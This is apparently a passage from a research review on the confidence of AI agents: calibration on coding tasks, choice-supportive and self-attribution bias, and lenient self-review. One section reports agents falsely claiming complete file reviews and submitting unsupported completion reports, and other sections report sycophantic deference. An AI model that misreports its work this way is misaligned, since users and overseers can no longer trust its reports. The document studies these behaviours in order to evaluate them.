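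Most of these gains are small, and many are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the main evidence is how often they go in the same direction. The big exception is Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. Its estimates before solving a problem were no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, but its estimates afterwards were fairly good.

Kale also checked whether the improvement appeared in the models' internal activations as well as in what they wrote. For the five open models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, Kale trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from these activations whether a model's answer is right. On factual questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it, so the activations had become more informative too. A probe that saw only the activations from before the answer, but was trained to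 imitate the later probe's outputs, reached 0.73, which suggests that some of that information was already there before the model answered.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues measure only calibration, and Cash and colleagues compare estimates before and after the work only for total scores. Kale also measures AUROC, a measure of discrimination, at both points, and discrimination can improve while calibration gets worse. The studies also differ in how much the model can learn by answering. Kale's models solved each problem carefully in writing and could use that working to judge the answer. A model that guesses whether one university sports team has higher grades than another has very little to go on afterwards.

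The timing differs too. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model gave its answers and its estimate in one reply, while Kale asked for the estimate in a separate prompt after the answer was complete. Kale's two commercial models are also about two years newer than Xu and colleagues' three. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The combined evidence seems to follow a consistent pattern, in which answering helps most when it involves work that the model can inspect.

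### Estimates from a second agent

A coding task takes dozens of actions, and each can provide evidence about whether the attempt will work. Kaddour and colleagues followed 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real changes to software projects in which hidden tests check each solution. A correct solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

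For each attempt, separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task and the original code. Others saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trajectory's steps. Two more saw the finished patch, and one of them had instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimate and, below it, the AUROC.

| Model (success rate) | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
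|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Nearly every average estimate is far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before starting were close to 100% for almost every task, so they could hardly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

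Between the first and last checkpoints during the work, confidence fell by 20 points for GPT and Gemini and by 41 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Average confidence on successes stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failures throughout, so falling confidence would be little help in deciding which attempts to stop early. Claude's confidence fell more on successes (46 points on average) than on failures (38), a weak but statistically significant relationship. GPT and Gemini showed no significant relationship between the fall and the outcome.

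The falls in confidence improved calibration in some cases. GPT's ECE went from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Lowering every estimate by a fixed amount would have had the same effect.

Confidence rose again once the patch was finished, most of all for Claude, from 17% to 61%. These estimates came from separate agents, and the one that reviewed the finished patch hadn't seen the trajectory, including any false starts or failed commands. Even so, a rational agent with accurate starting beliefs would give about the same average over these 100 tasks whichever part of the evidence it saw. Claude's averages of 64%, 17% and 61% therefore can't all be right, and none matches the actual success rate of 27%.

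All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed than after reading the patch. One task, adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, shows how this could happen. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing an exact name inside another program, Chromium. The agent that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch shifts attention from what could go wrong to whether the code looks reasonable.

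The evidence that models' estimates distinguish success from failure better before acting than after is thin. For GPT, the AUROC was 0.62 before acting (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). For Claude, it was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) before and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) after. The agreement among all three models is suggestive, but if either direction were equally likely, three models would agree by chance one time in four. The 37-point rise in the example isn't typical, since GPT's average estimate rose by only 3 points and Claude's fell by 3. A safer conclusion is that reading the finished patch didn't noticeably help, which is surprising given how much more information the models had.

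The two estimates may still contain different information. Taking the higher of the two for each task gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, better than either estimate alone, but it also worsened overconfidence.

### Does looking for bugs help?

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. In one case, a one-line patch was meant to make a book identifier appear in Open Library's search results. The ordinary reviewer thought the patch matched the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because a later function would drop the new field before the results reached the user, and the patch did fail.

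That reviewer had found a real problem. But since most patches fail on this benchmark, a reviewer could also improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell on working and broken patches. GPT's fell by almost the same amount on both, as the first section reported. Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so the instruction seems to have helped these two models tell working patches from broken ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, however, because so few patches worked.

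For GPT, a statistical correction produced better-calibrated estimates than the bug hunt. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts a model's raw estimates into probabilities, using past cases whose results are known. It reduced the ordinary reviewer's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviewer. But giving every patch the overall success rate would also produce a very low ECE. The bug hunt also took about twice as many steps as the ordinary review and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

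### Estimates from the agent doing the work

Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task for its estimates. Their first experiment asked only before the model acted, on 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake, but every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested still predicted more successes than it achieved. Most were better than chance at picking out the tasks they could solve. More capable models generally weren't better at this, except in the Claude family, where they were also less overconfident. Since these models were overconfident before acting, overconfidence after acting isn't in itself a sign that acting caused it.

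Their third experiment tracks the estimate through longer tasks. Agents worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software issues, and gave a new estimate after every tool call. The experiment used ten set-ups, five with OpenAI models and five with Claude models, some of which differed only in whether the model used reasoning. The first estimate comes after the first tool call, so it is very early but not strictly an estimate before acting.

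Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that did not.

Discrimination rose during the work for the OpenAI models, except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. For the Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below where it had started. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly, and the separation shrank as it caught up.

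After submission, the agents gave one more estimate, and several Sonnet models' discrimination improved sharply. The reason is unclear, since the code hadn't changed, but the new prompt stated that somebody would now test the repository, and it no longer allowed for later repairs. Between the first estimate and this last one, discrimination improved significantly in only four of the ten set-ups: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

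### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' study, while the Claude Sonnet models' average estimates rose in Barkan and colleagues' study. The studies differ in at least five ways that could affect these results.

One difference between the studies is who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues' agent has its own reasoning and earlier estimates in the same conversation, so its new estimates may stay close to the earlier ones. Kaddour and colleagues' assessor reads a trajectory it did not produce. Because it has no plan of its own for finishing the task, it may treat a long series of searches and errors as a sign of trouble even when the agent has already planned its next step.

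The wording of the prompts could have a similar effect. Kaddour and colleagues ask the assessor to consider whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues tell the agent that it has more tool calls than it needs, and ask whether it will succeed with the remaining calls. Half-finished work looks bad under the first prompt but normal under the second. The bug-hunting result shows that wording alone can move these models' averages by 12 to 15 points. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because confidence fell between the three checkpoints even though the prompt stayed the same.

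SWE-bench Pro was built to be hard, and harder tasks tend to produce longer and messier trajectories. That might explain why confidence fell in one study, but it can't justify the rise in the other, because the Sonnet models were already too confident at the start.

The model makes some difference, because GPT-4o's confidence fell in the same experiment where the Sonnet models' rose. But no model appears in both studies, so their results can't be compared directly. The company that made the model doesn't alone explain the difference either, because Claude models show both patterns.

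The last difference is in how the studies average estimates, which could produce a rise even if no agent became more confident while working. Kaddour and colleagues take estimates at fixed fractions of each run, so every run is unfinished at every checkpoint. Barkan and colleagues average estimates by number of tool calls, and they include a finished run's last estimate in all later averages. Suppose agents give 60% while working and 90% when they decide they are done. If a tenth of the runs have finished by call 10 and half by call 30, the average rises from 63% to 75%. Plotting Barkan and colleagues' data by the fraction of each run completed would show how much of the rise remains.

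These explanations aren't exclusive, and I would expect a mixture.

Who gives the estimate also limits what each study can show about choice. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors read work that another agent had produced, so a change in their estimates can reflect the information they saw or the prompt they received, but not a bias towards an option they had picked. (The study also ran a small test of a separate question, whether a model favours patches by its own kind.) Barkan and colleagues' agents did choose, but they also learned about the task with every call, so the study can't separate the effect of having chosen from other effects.

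The newest models tested in either study date from late 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on models released since mid-2026.

### Reports that the work is finished

Users of coding agents rarely ask for a probability. They read the closing message, in which the agent usually says that the work is done. A single run can be enough to show that a statement in this message is false, as when an agent writes that it read all 40 files but its tool calls show that it opened 12. Showing that an agent's estimates are overconfident takes many cases. If it gives a patch a 90% chance and the patch fails, the estimate may still have been good, because one in ten such patches should fail.

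Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measure false statements of this second kind. They define overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own transcript contradicts, regardless of the result's quality. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives agents a set of files to review in five scenarios, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into the model's context, so every task is feasible. The scoring leniently counts a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context.

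Twelve models from 2026 did 1,140 runs in total. In 67.9% of these runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The table shows results for some of the models, as percentages of all runs by each model.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
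|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so users can infer very little from the claim about how much the agent did. A false claim can also hide problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

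These rates shouldn't be read as typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias the results against that model.

A similar distinction appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents. It counts a final report as unsupported only if the record of the work contradicts it, so failing a hidden test isn't enough. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run, so the report would have been false even if the program worked perfectly. Like the estimates above, the errors lean towards success. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none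 of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

Some closing statements are harder to classify because they concern what the work achieves as well as what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined, or 69.3%, overstate the success of the task. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the requested pull request used. Others said that their code handled a particular condition when it didn't. Saying without qualification that code works is close to giving an estimate of 100%, and an agent can say it sincerely after a passing test that covers only part of the job. Such a claim may come from overconfidence, unlike a claim to have read an unopened file, which involves no uncertain outcome for the agent to misjudge.

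The causes may also differ. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, because the people or models grading them often can't tell whether the work was done. They didn't test this. If they are right, an agent could write "all files reviewed" in its report and still give a low probability when asked whether it had found every defect. A study that infers confidence from closing messages would then measure what training rewards an agent for writing, and could find a rise after acting that doesn't appear in the agent's stated probabilities.

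## Does seeing its own choice make a model more confident when it has learned nothing new?

An agent gains information with almost every action, so studies of whole tasks can't isolate the effect of choosing. That requires an experiment that holds the evidence fixed and varies only the choice. Psychologists tried this with people decades before anyone tried it with language models.

### Bets, job candidates and moving dots

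Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning, as Brownstein (2003) describes in *The Effects of Coherence-Based Reasoning on Betting Decisions*. People who had just bet gave more optimistic ratings than people about to bet, although buying a ticket reveals nothing about a horse. However, the two groups were different people, and some of those still waiting may have been less sure which horse to back. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) found the same pattern among visitors playing games of pure chance in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*.

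Brownstein had each participant rate every horse in a simulated race, three times before betting and once after. Ratings of the chosen horse rose right after the bet, but they had also risen over the three earlier ratings, even among people who didn't expect to bet. So some of the rise came before the bet, while participants were still forming a preference.

Choosing can also distort people's memory of the options. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), 142 students chose between two job candidates, each with four good and four bad features. Five minutes later, the students saw those 16 features mixed with four new ones and said which candidate, if either, each feature belonged to. Their answers favoured the candidate they had chosen by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. For other students choosing between blind dates or roommates, the figure ranged from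 0.22 to 0.44. In the job candidate study, the bias extended to the new features (0.17), which can't have influenced the choice because the students hadn't seen them yet.

A similar effect appears in simple perception. In Jazayeri and Movshon's *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding* (2007), six people watched a field of dots for one second. Between 3% and 12% of the dots moved together, in a direction within 22 degrees of a marked line, and the rest moved randomly. The viewers said whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of the line, and on about 30% of trials they then pointed in the direction of the motion. Their estimates were biased away from the line, towards the side they had just picked, and the bias was largest when the motion was hardest to see. Jazayeri and Movshon attributed this to the brain relying on the neurons that best separate the two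 sides, rather than to a wish to agree with the first answer.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, explain the same data as an effect of the decision itself. Suppose a viewer thinks the motion is clockwise with probability 0.7, and would estimate 10 degrees clockwise if that is right and 5 degrees anticlockwise if it is wrong. The best estimate is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 degrees clockwise. In their model, deciding on "clockwise" sets its probability to 1 and the alternative's to 0, so the estimate jumps to 10. The estimate becomes less accurate but stays consistent with the decision, and the viewer no longer has to keep track of the rejected option.

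Stocker and Simoncelli see the same principle in a study where people chose between two kitchen appliances they had rated equally, then rated the chosen one higher. However, free-choice studies like this have a statistical flaw that can produce the same pattern without any bias.

### The same question, with and without the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues looked for choice-supportive bias in language models, using an experimental design that nobody could use on people. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint.

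In the first turn, the model answered a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. One option was the true latitude and the other was 50% higher or lower. The model got about 76% of these questions right. It had to reply "My answer is:" followed by a letter, and Kumaran and colleagues calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two letters. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers adjusted them with a formula fitted to the model's success rate on 40,000 other questions. The formula turns a raw 99%, for example, into about 80%.

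The second turn repeated the question and the model's reply, with either the letter it had chosen or "xx" in its place. It then gave advice, supposedly from another language model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced by "xx". The prompt gave this invented adviser's accuracy as 50% to 100%, in steps of ten. The model then gave its final answer, and Kumaran and colleagues again read its confidence in the option it chose first, even if it had switched. These variations make 36 versions of the second turn, and the model saw each of 2,000 questions once in every version.

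A person who has answered a question remembers the answer, and often how sure they felt, even if an experimenter hides the answer from them. A language model's only record of an earlier turn is normally the text in its context, so replacing its answer letter with "xx" removes its record of the choice.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options. No particular choice existed at that point, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. The experimenters then let the model draw an option at random and placed it in the conversation. The model's later preference followed that option in about 99% of cases.

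### What happened when Gemma saw its answer

Averaged across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The figure below for hidden answers with blank advice is derived from the others.

| Advice | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
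| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The blank row is the cleanest comparison, because the model gets no new information there except, in one case, its earlier answer. But sticking to an answer doesn't by itself show bias. The model draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, so when its first answer is hidden, it will sometimes draw the other letter without reconsidering. A sensible person with no new information would also repeat their answer.

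The change in confidence is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who started with the same confidence and received the same advice. In the next table, a positive score means the model ended up more confident in its first answer than the ideal reasoner, and a negative score means less confident. The scores don't depend on the model's actual success rate.

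| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Blank | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When the advice is blank, the ideal reasoner keeps its first confidence, so the score is the average change in confidence between the two turns. Gemma 3 12B became 21 points more confident after seeing its own answer, but its confidence hardly changed when it saw "xx" instead. The larger Gemma and GPT-4o each became about 14 points more confident than they were in the first turn. GPT-4o did a harder version of the task, with options much closer together, because it got 93% right on the standard one.

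### Weighing one piece of advice

Suppose the model has picked b with a confidence of 0.75, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a. If a is right, the chance was 70%. Bayes' rule gives

P(b right | adviser picks a) = (0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

The model should lose 19 points of confidence and keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence from 0.75 to 0.27, and it would switch to answer a.

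If the adviser had agreed, the right confidence would have been 0.875. Gemma's confidence moved 1.095 times as far as it should have after agreeing advice, which would give 0.89. This is close to rational. Kumaran and colleagues note that the pattern is the opposite of confirmation bias, in which people give too much weight to evidence that supports their own view.

The formula also implies that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. The next table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

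| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma 3 12B switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model's behavior is hardest to justify in the first row, where the prompt described an adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question, which is no better than a coin flip. The model should have ignored the advice, but it usually deferred to it unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

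One possible objection is that the formula treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, although both had learned from the same data, according to the prompt. But allowing for shared mistakes makes the model's reaction look worse in the example above. If the two are right together 60% of the time, rather than the 52.5% that independence implies, the model's confidence after a disagreement should be 0.60 instead of 0.56.

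The other models overreacted too, by a factor of 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. When its answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B still overreacted by a factor of about 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The two errors can therefore offset each other. Gemma 3 27B's score for opposing advice with its answer shown combines a boost from seeing its choice with an overreaction to that advice, and the result, 0.007, looks almost perfectly rational.

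Some of this deference is reasonable, even if the models defer too much. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record, and an apparently credible outside source swayed them far more often than a user's own opinion did. Gemma likewise changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer too much, but they didn't test this.

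Models can also change their answers when a challenge contains no evidence. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that a single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to replace its recommended price with a suggested one, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised more cautiously. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested repeated persuasion, found that models with low initial confidence, such as Gemma, were easier to persuade. Asking for a confidence score alongside the answer also made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for a score may therefore make the answer being measured easier to change, a problem that Kumaran and colleagues avoided by reading token probabilities instead.

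### Three other explanations

A model might stick to its visible answer because it copies the letter and ignores the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers is even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice, so it was clearly still using the question. But these questions were easy for the model, and a tendency to repeat a letter could matter much more when a model is unsure. Swapping the answer on the difficult latitude questions would be a stronger test.

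The main cause of the effect can't be that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights, because most of the effect remains when the facts are in the conversation too. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by inventing cities with four-letter names and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. The model got 76.0% right, as before, and changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its earlier answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. That gap is 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment. The bias was not significantly smaller according to the preprint's main text, but it was according to a figure caption. The experiment doesn't remove one advantage of the visible answer, which was still easier to find than one entry among 400.

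In the most important control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model "of similar size", with unknown accuracy, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This counts against the idea that any visible answer acts as an anchor.

The result doesn't quite show that the effect depends on ownership alone, because the label also changed what the model knew about the answer's source. A model might reasonably trust its own earlier answer more than one from an outside source whose accuracy is unknown. A fairer comparison would attribute the answer to another instance of the same model with the same accuracy. Still, it's odd that the outside source's answer had no measurable effect, since in the same experiment a second outside source, no more accurate than a coin toss, could make Gemma change its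 answer.

Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices* (2007), found a human counterpart to both the planted answer and the changed label. They falsely reminded some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected. The participants' memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen, rather than the one they had actually chosen.

### Can information in the answer justify the rise?

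Seeing its answer could give Gemma very little new information, because it still had the question and could work through it again. Yet its confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.96, which multiplies the odds by eight, from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. To justify that increase, an independent second opinion would have to be right eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. Gemma's own answers are right about 76% of the time, and they are not independent of Gemma.

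The success rates lead to the same conclusion. When the advice was blank and Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed that answer, so its accuracy stayed the same while its confidence rose by 21 points on average. Its first confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.09, so on average it was at most 9 points below the success rate. If this calibration held for the test questions, the rise more than corrected any initial underconfidence and left Gemma overconfident by at least 12 points on average.

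A more serious objection is that the number may not measure confidence at all. The probability of "b" after the words "My final answer is:" is the probability that the model writes "b" next. In ordinary conversations, an assistant that has just answered b and heard nothing new will say b again, so that letter is easy to predict whether or not b is right. The formula for softening the probabilities was also fitted only to first answers, not to repeated ones. On this view, part of the 21 points reflects a habit of repeating earlier answers, and not necessarily a higher estimate that b is correct. The even-number test doesn't settle this, because it shows only that strong knowledge can override the habit.

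### Is "xx" a fair comparison?

The hidden condition could also make a model think that something was wrong with its first attempt. The first prompt warns the model that it must answer a or b or be "scored wrong", but the conversation then shows it answering "xx". The second prompt explains that the model's answer has been replaced, but still tells it that it may change its original answer.

For Gemma 3 12B, this doesn't seem to have mattered, because its average confidence after "xx" was almost exactly what it had been before. Confidence fell by 8 points for the larger Gemma and 15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when it saw "xx" and blank advice. It got 77.9% of the questions right, so if its probabilities had stayed the same, drawing a second answer would have changed at most about 34% of its answers. The figure would be lower than that if some questions were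 harder than others, as real questions are, so the "xx" prompt probably disturbed GPT-4o's judgement.

Part of the fall could be a legitimate correction. A model tends to pick an option that the first prompt happened to favour, so its confidence in that option should fall a little when the wording changes, much as in the optimizer's curse. Whatever the reason for the fall, GPT-4o's bias is 29 points when "shown" is compared with "hidden", but 14 when "shown" is compared with the first turn. The second figure is safer because it doesn't depend on "xx", though it does depend on the two turns' prompts being otherwise comparable. A better control could ensure this by asking the second question in a new conversation, where there is no first answer to hide.

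### The same effect without repeating a letter

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense came closest to a replication in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options for multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The proposed answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models were from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters.

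All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, and this held for all three ways of asking. The table gives the average difference in points.

| How the model gave its confidence | All six models | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 | 16 |
| Percentage | 18 | 32 |
| Verbal label, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 20 |

This experiment answers the objection about repetition. The model has to write "true", a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high", none of which repeats the answer it can see. The effect is still about as large as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, and Gemma 3 27B shows it in both. The effect was smallest in Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points.

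The models hadn't chosen these answers, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed every option in both positions. Strictly speaking, this is self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same answer more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In a language model, though, this is hard to distinguish from bias caused by choosing. If "My answer is b" appears in the model's turn, the model has the same text to work from whether it or an experimenter wrote those words. Choosing can affect the model later only through what it adds to the conversation, which is usually an answer in the model's turn.

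It's less clear which of the two positions distorts the model's judgement. A user who asks whether an answer is right may seem to doubt it, which could lower the model's confidence when the answer is in the user's turn. In ordinary use, it may also be sensible for a model to trust an answer in its own turn, because it would normally have worked on the question to produce it. The experiment removed this reason for trust by putting wrong answers in the model's turn three times out of four. But the model could see the question each time, so if it had reconsidered the question, it would have had little need to rely on who had answered. Calibration was also better on average when the answer came from the user, which suggests that the model errs more in how it treats answers in its own turn.

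A survey of more models had similar results. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted memory and evaluation tasks from human studies and tested 19 models in up to five scenarios. They found that models may describe or rate options in ways that support their initial choices.

### From quiz questions to agents

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Their results extend beyond questions about latitude. On four-option factual questions, seeing its own answer multiplied Gemma 3 12B's odds on that answer by about four, enough to raise a confidence of 0.75 to 0.92. A statistical model fitted to those questions also closely predicted Gemma's confidence on mathematics problems. But both tests used the same small model. The comparison couldn't include DeepSeek's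 7-billion-parameter model, because that model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, is the closest case to a present-day agent. It changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 42.6% when that answer was hidden. OpenAI doesn't give access to its token probabilities, so there is no measure of its confidence. The result is also less clearly a bias than Gemma's. The reasoning behind o1-preview's first answer was no longer in the conversation, so the answer could serve as evidence of what the model had concluded.

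An agent at work usually sees more than these models did, because its conversation contains the arguments for its choice and the results of its actions as well as the choice itself. A one-letter answer contains no arguments to reread. Arguments that a model wrote for fix A could make it favour A more strongly, or it could check them and find flaws. Switching can also take an agent more work. Once it has edited six files, staying with its plan may be the right decision even if its confidence has fallen. Using how rarely it changes course as a measure of confidence would then overstate that confidence.

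Overreaction to opposing evidence could matter at least as much for agents as the confidence boost from choosing. An agent receives error messages, test results and reviewers' comments, some of them wrong. If it overreacted to these as Gemma did to opposing advice, one unreliable test could make it abandon a working patch. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* offers some support for this concern. It found that a false answer from a lookup tool the model had called was persuasive, and that most models were nearly as easily swayed when a user merely reported what the tool had returned. Nobody has compared such reactions in a working agent with a Bayesian standard.

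The measures of confidence also differ. The 21-point rise was in Gemma's token probabilities, while evaluators of agents mostly ask for a stated probability. Kumaran (2026) finds in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the two are not interchangeable, so the rise does not show how much an agent's stated confidence would increase after it made a choice.

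## Do models judge an action more leniently once it is their own?

A developer can ask a coding agent to rate its own patch in the same conversation, right after the agent writes it, or paste the patch into a new conversation with the same model and ask for a rating there. The model and the patch are the same in both cases, so the two ratings should agree on average.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to rate an action as more correct or less risky when it appears as their own earlier work. Quiz experiments had already shown this for one-letter answers, but patches and tool calls are closer to what agents produce and give the model much more to inspect.

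### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues compared three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the user's message contains a proposed patch and asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** one prompt asks the model to write a patch and rate it in the same reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch is in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The ten models tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all were released by August 2025. The test of code correctness used software issues from SWE-bench that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch in a single step and rated it out of ten, and the benchmark's tests showed whether the patch worked.

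GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the chance that GPT-5 ranked a random broken patch above a random working one (with ties counting half) was 1%, 8% and 11%, respectively.

AUROC fell because the extra leniency raised ratings of broken patches more than ratings of working ones. This may be partly because working patches were already rated near the top of the scale. A developer therefore can't restore the AUROC by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

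The fall in AUROC also suggests that the leniency is unjustified. An agent's own choice can be evidence that an action is good, if the agent reasoned carefully before choosing. But a rational rater that can read a patch and also knows who wrote it has more information than one that can only read it. It should separate working patches from broken ones at least as well, yet GPT-5 did worse.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 when Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches on a harder benchmark. The broken patches in Khullar and colleagues' test were probably easy to recognise, so their result shows that models can overlook obvious faults in their own work. It is weaker evidence about subtle faults, which a model might miss in any format.

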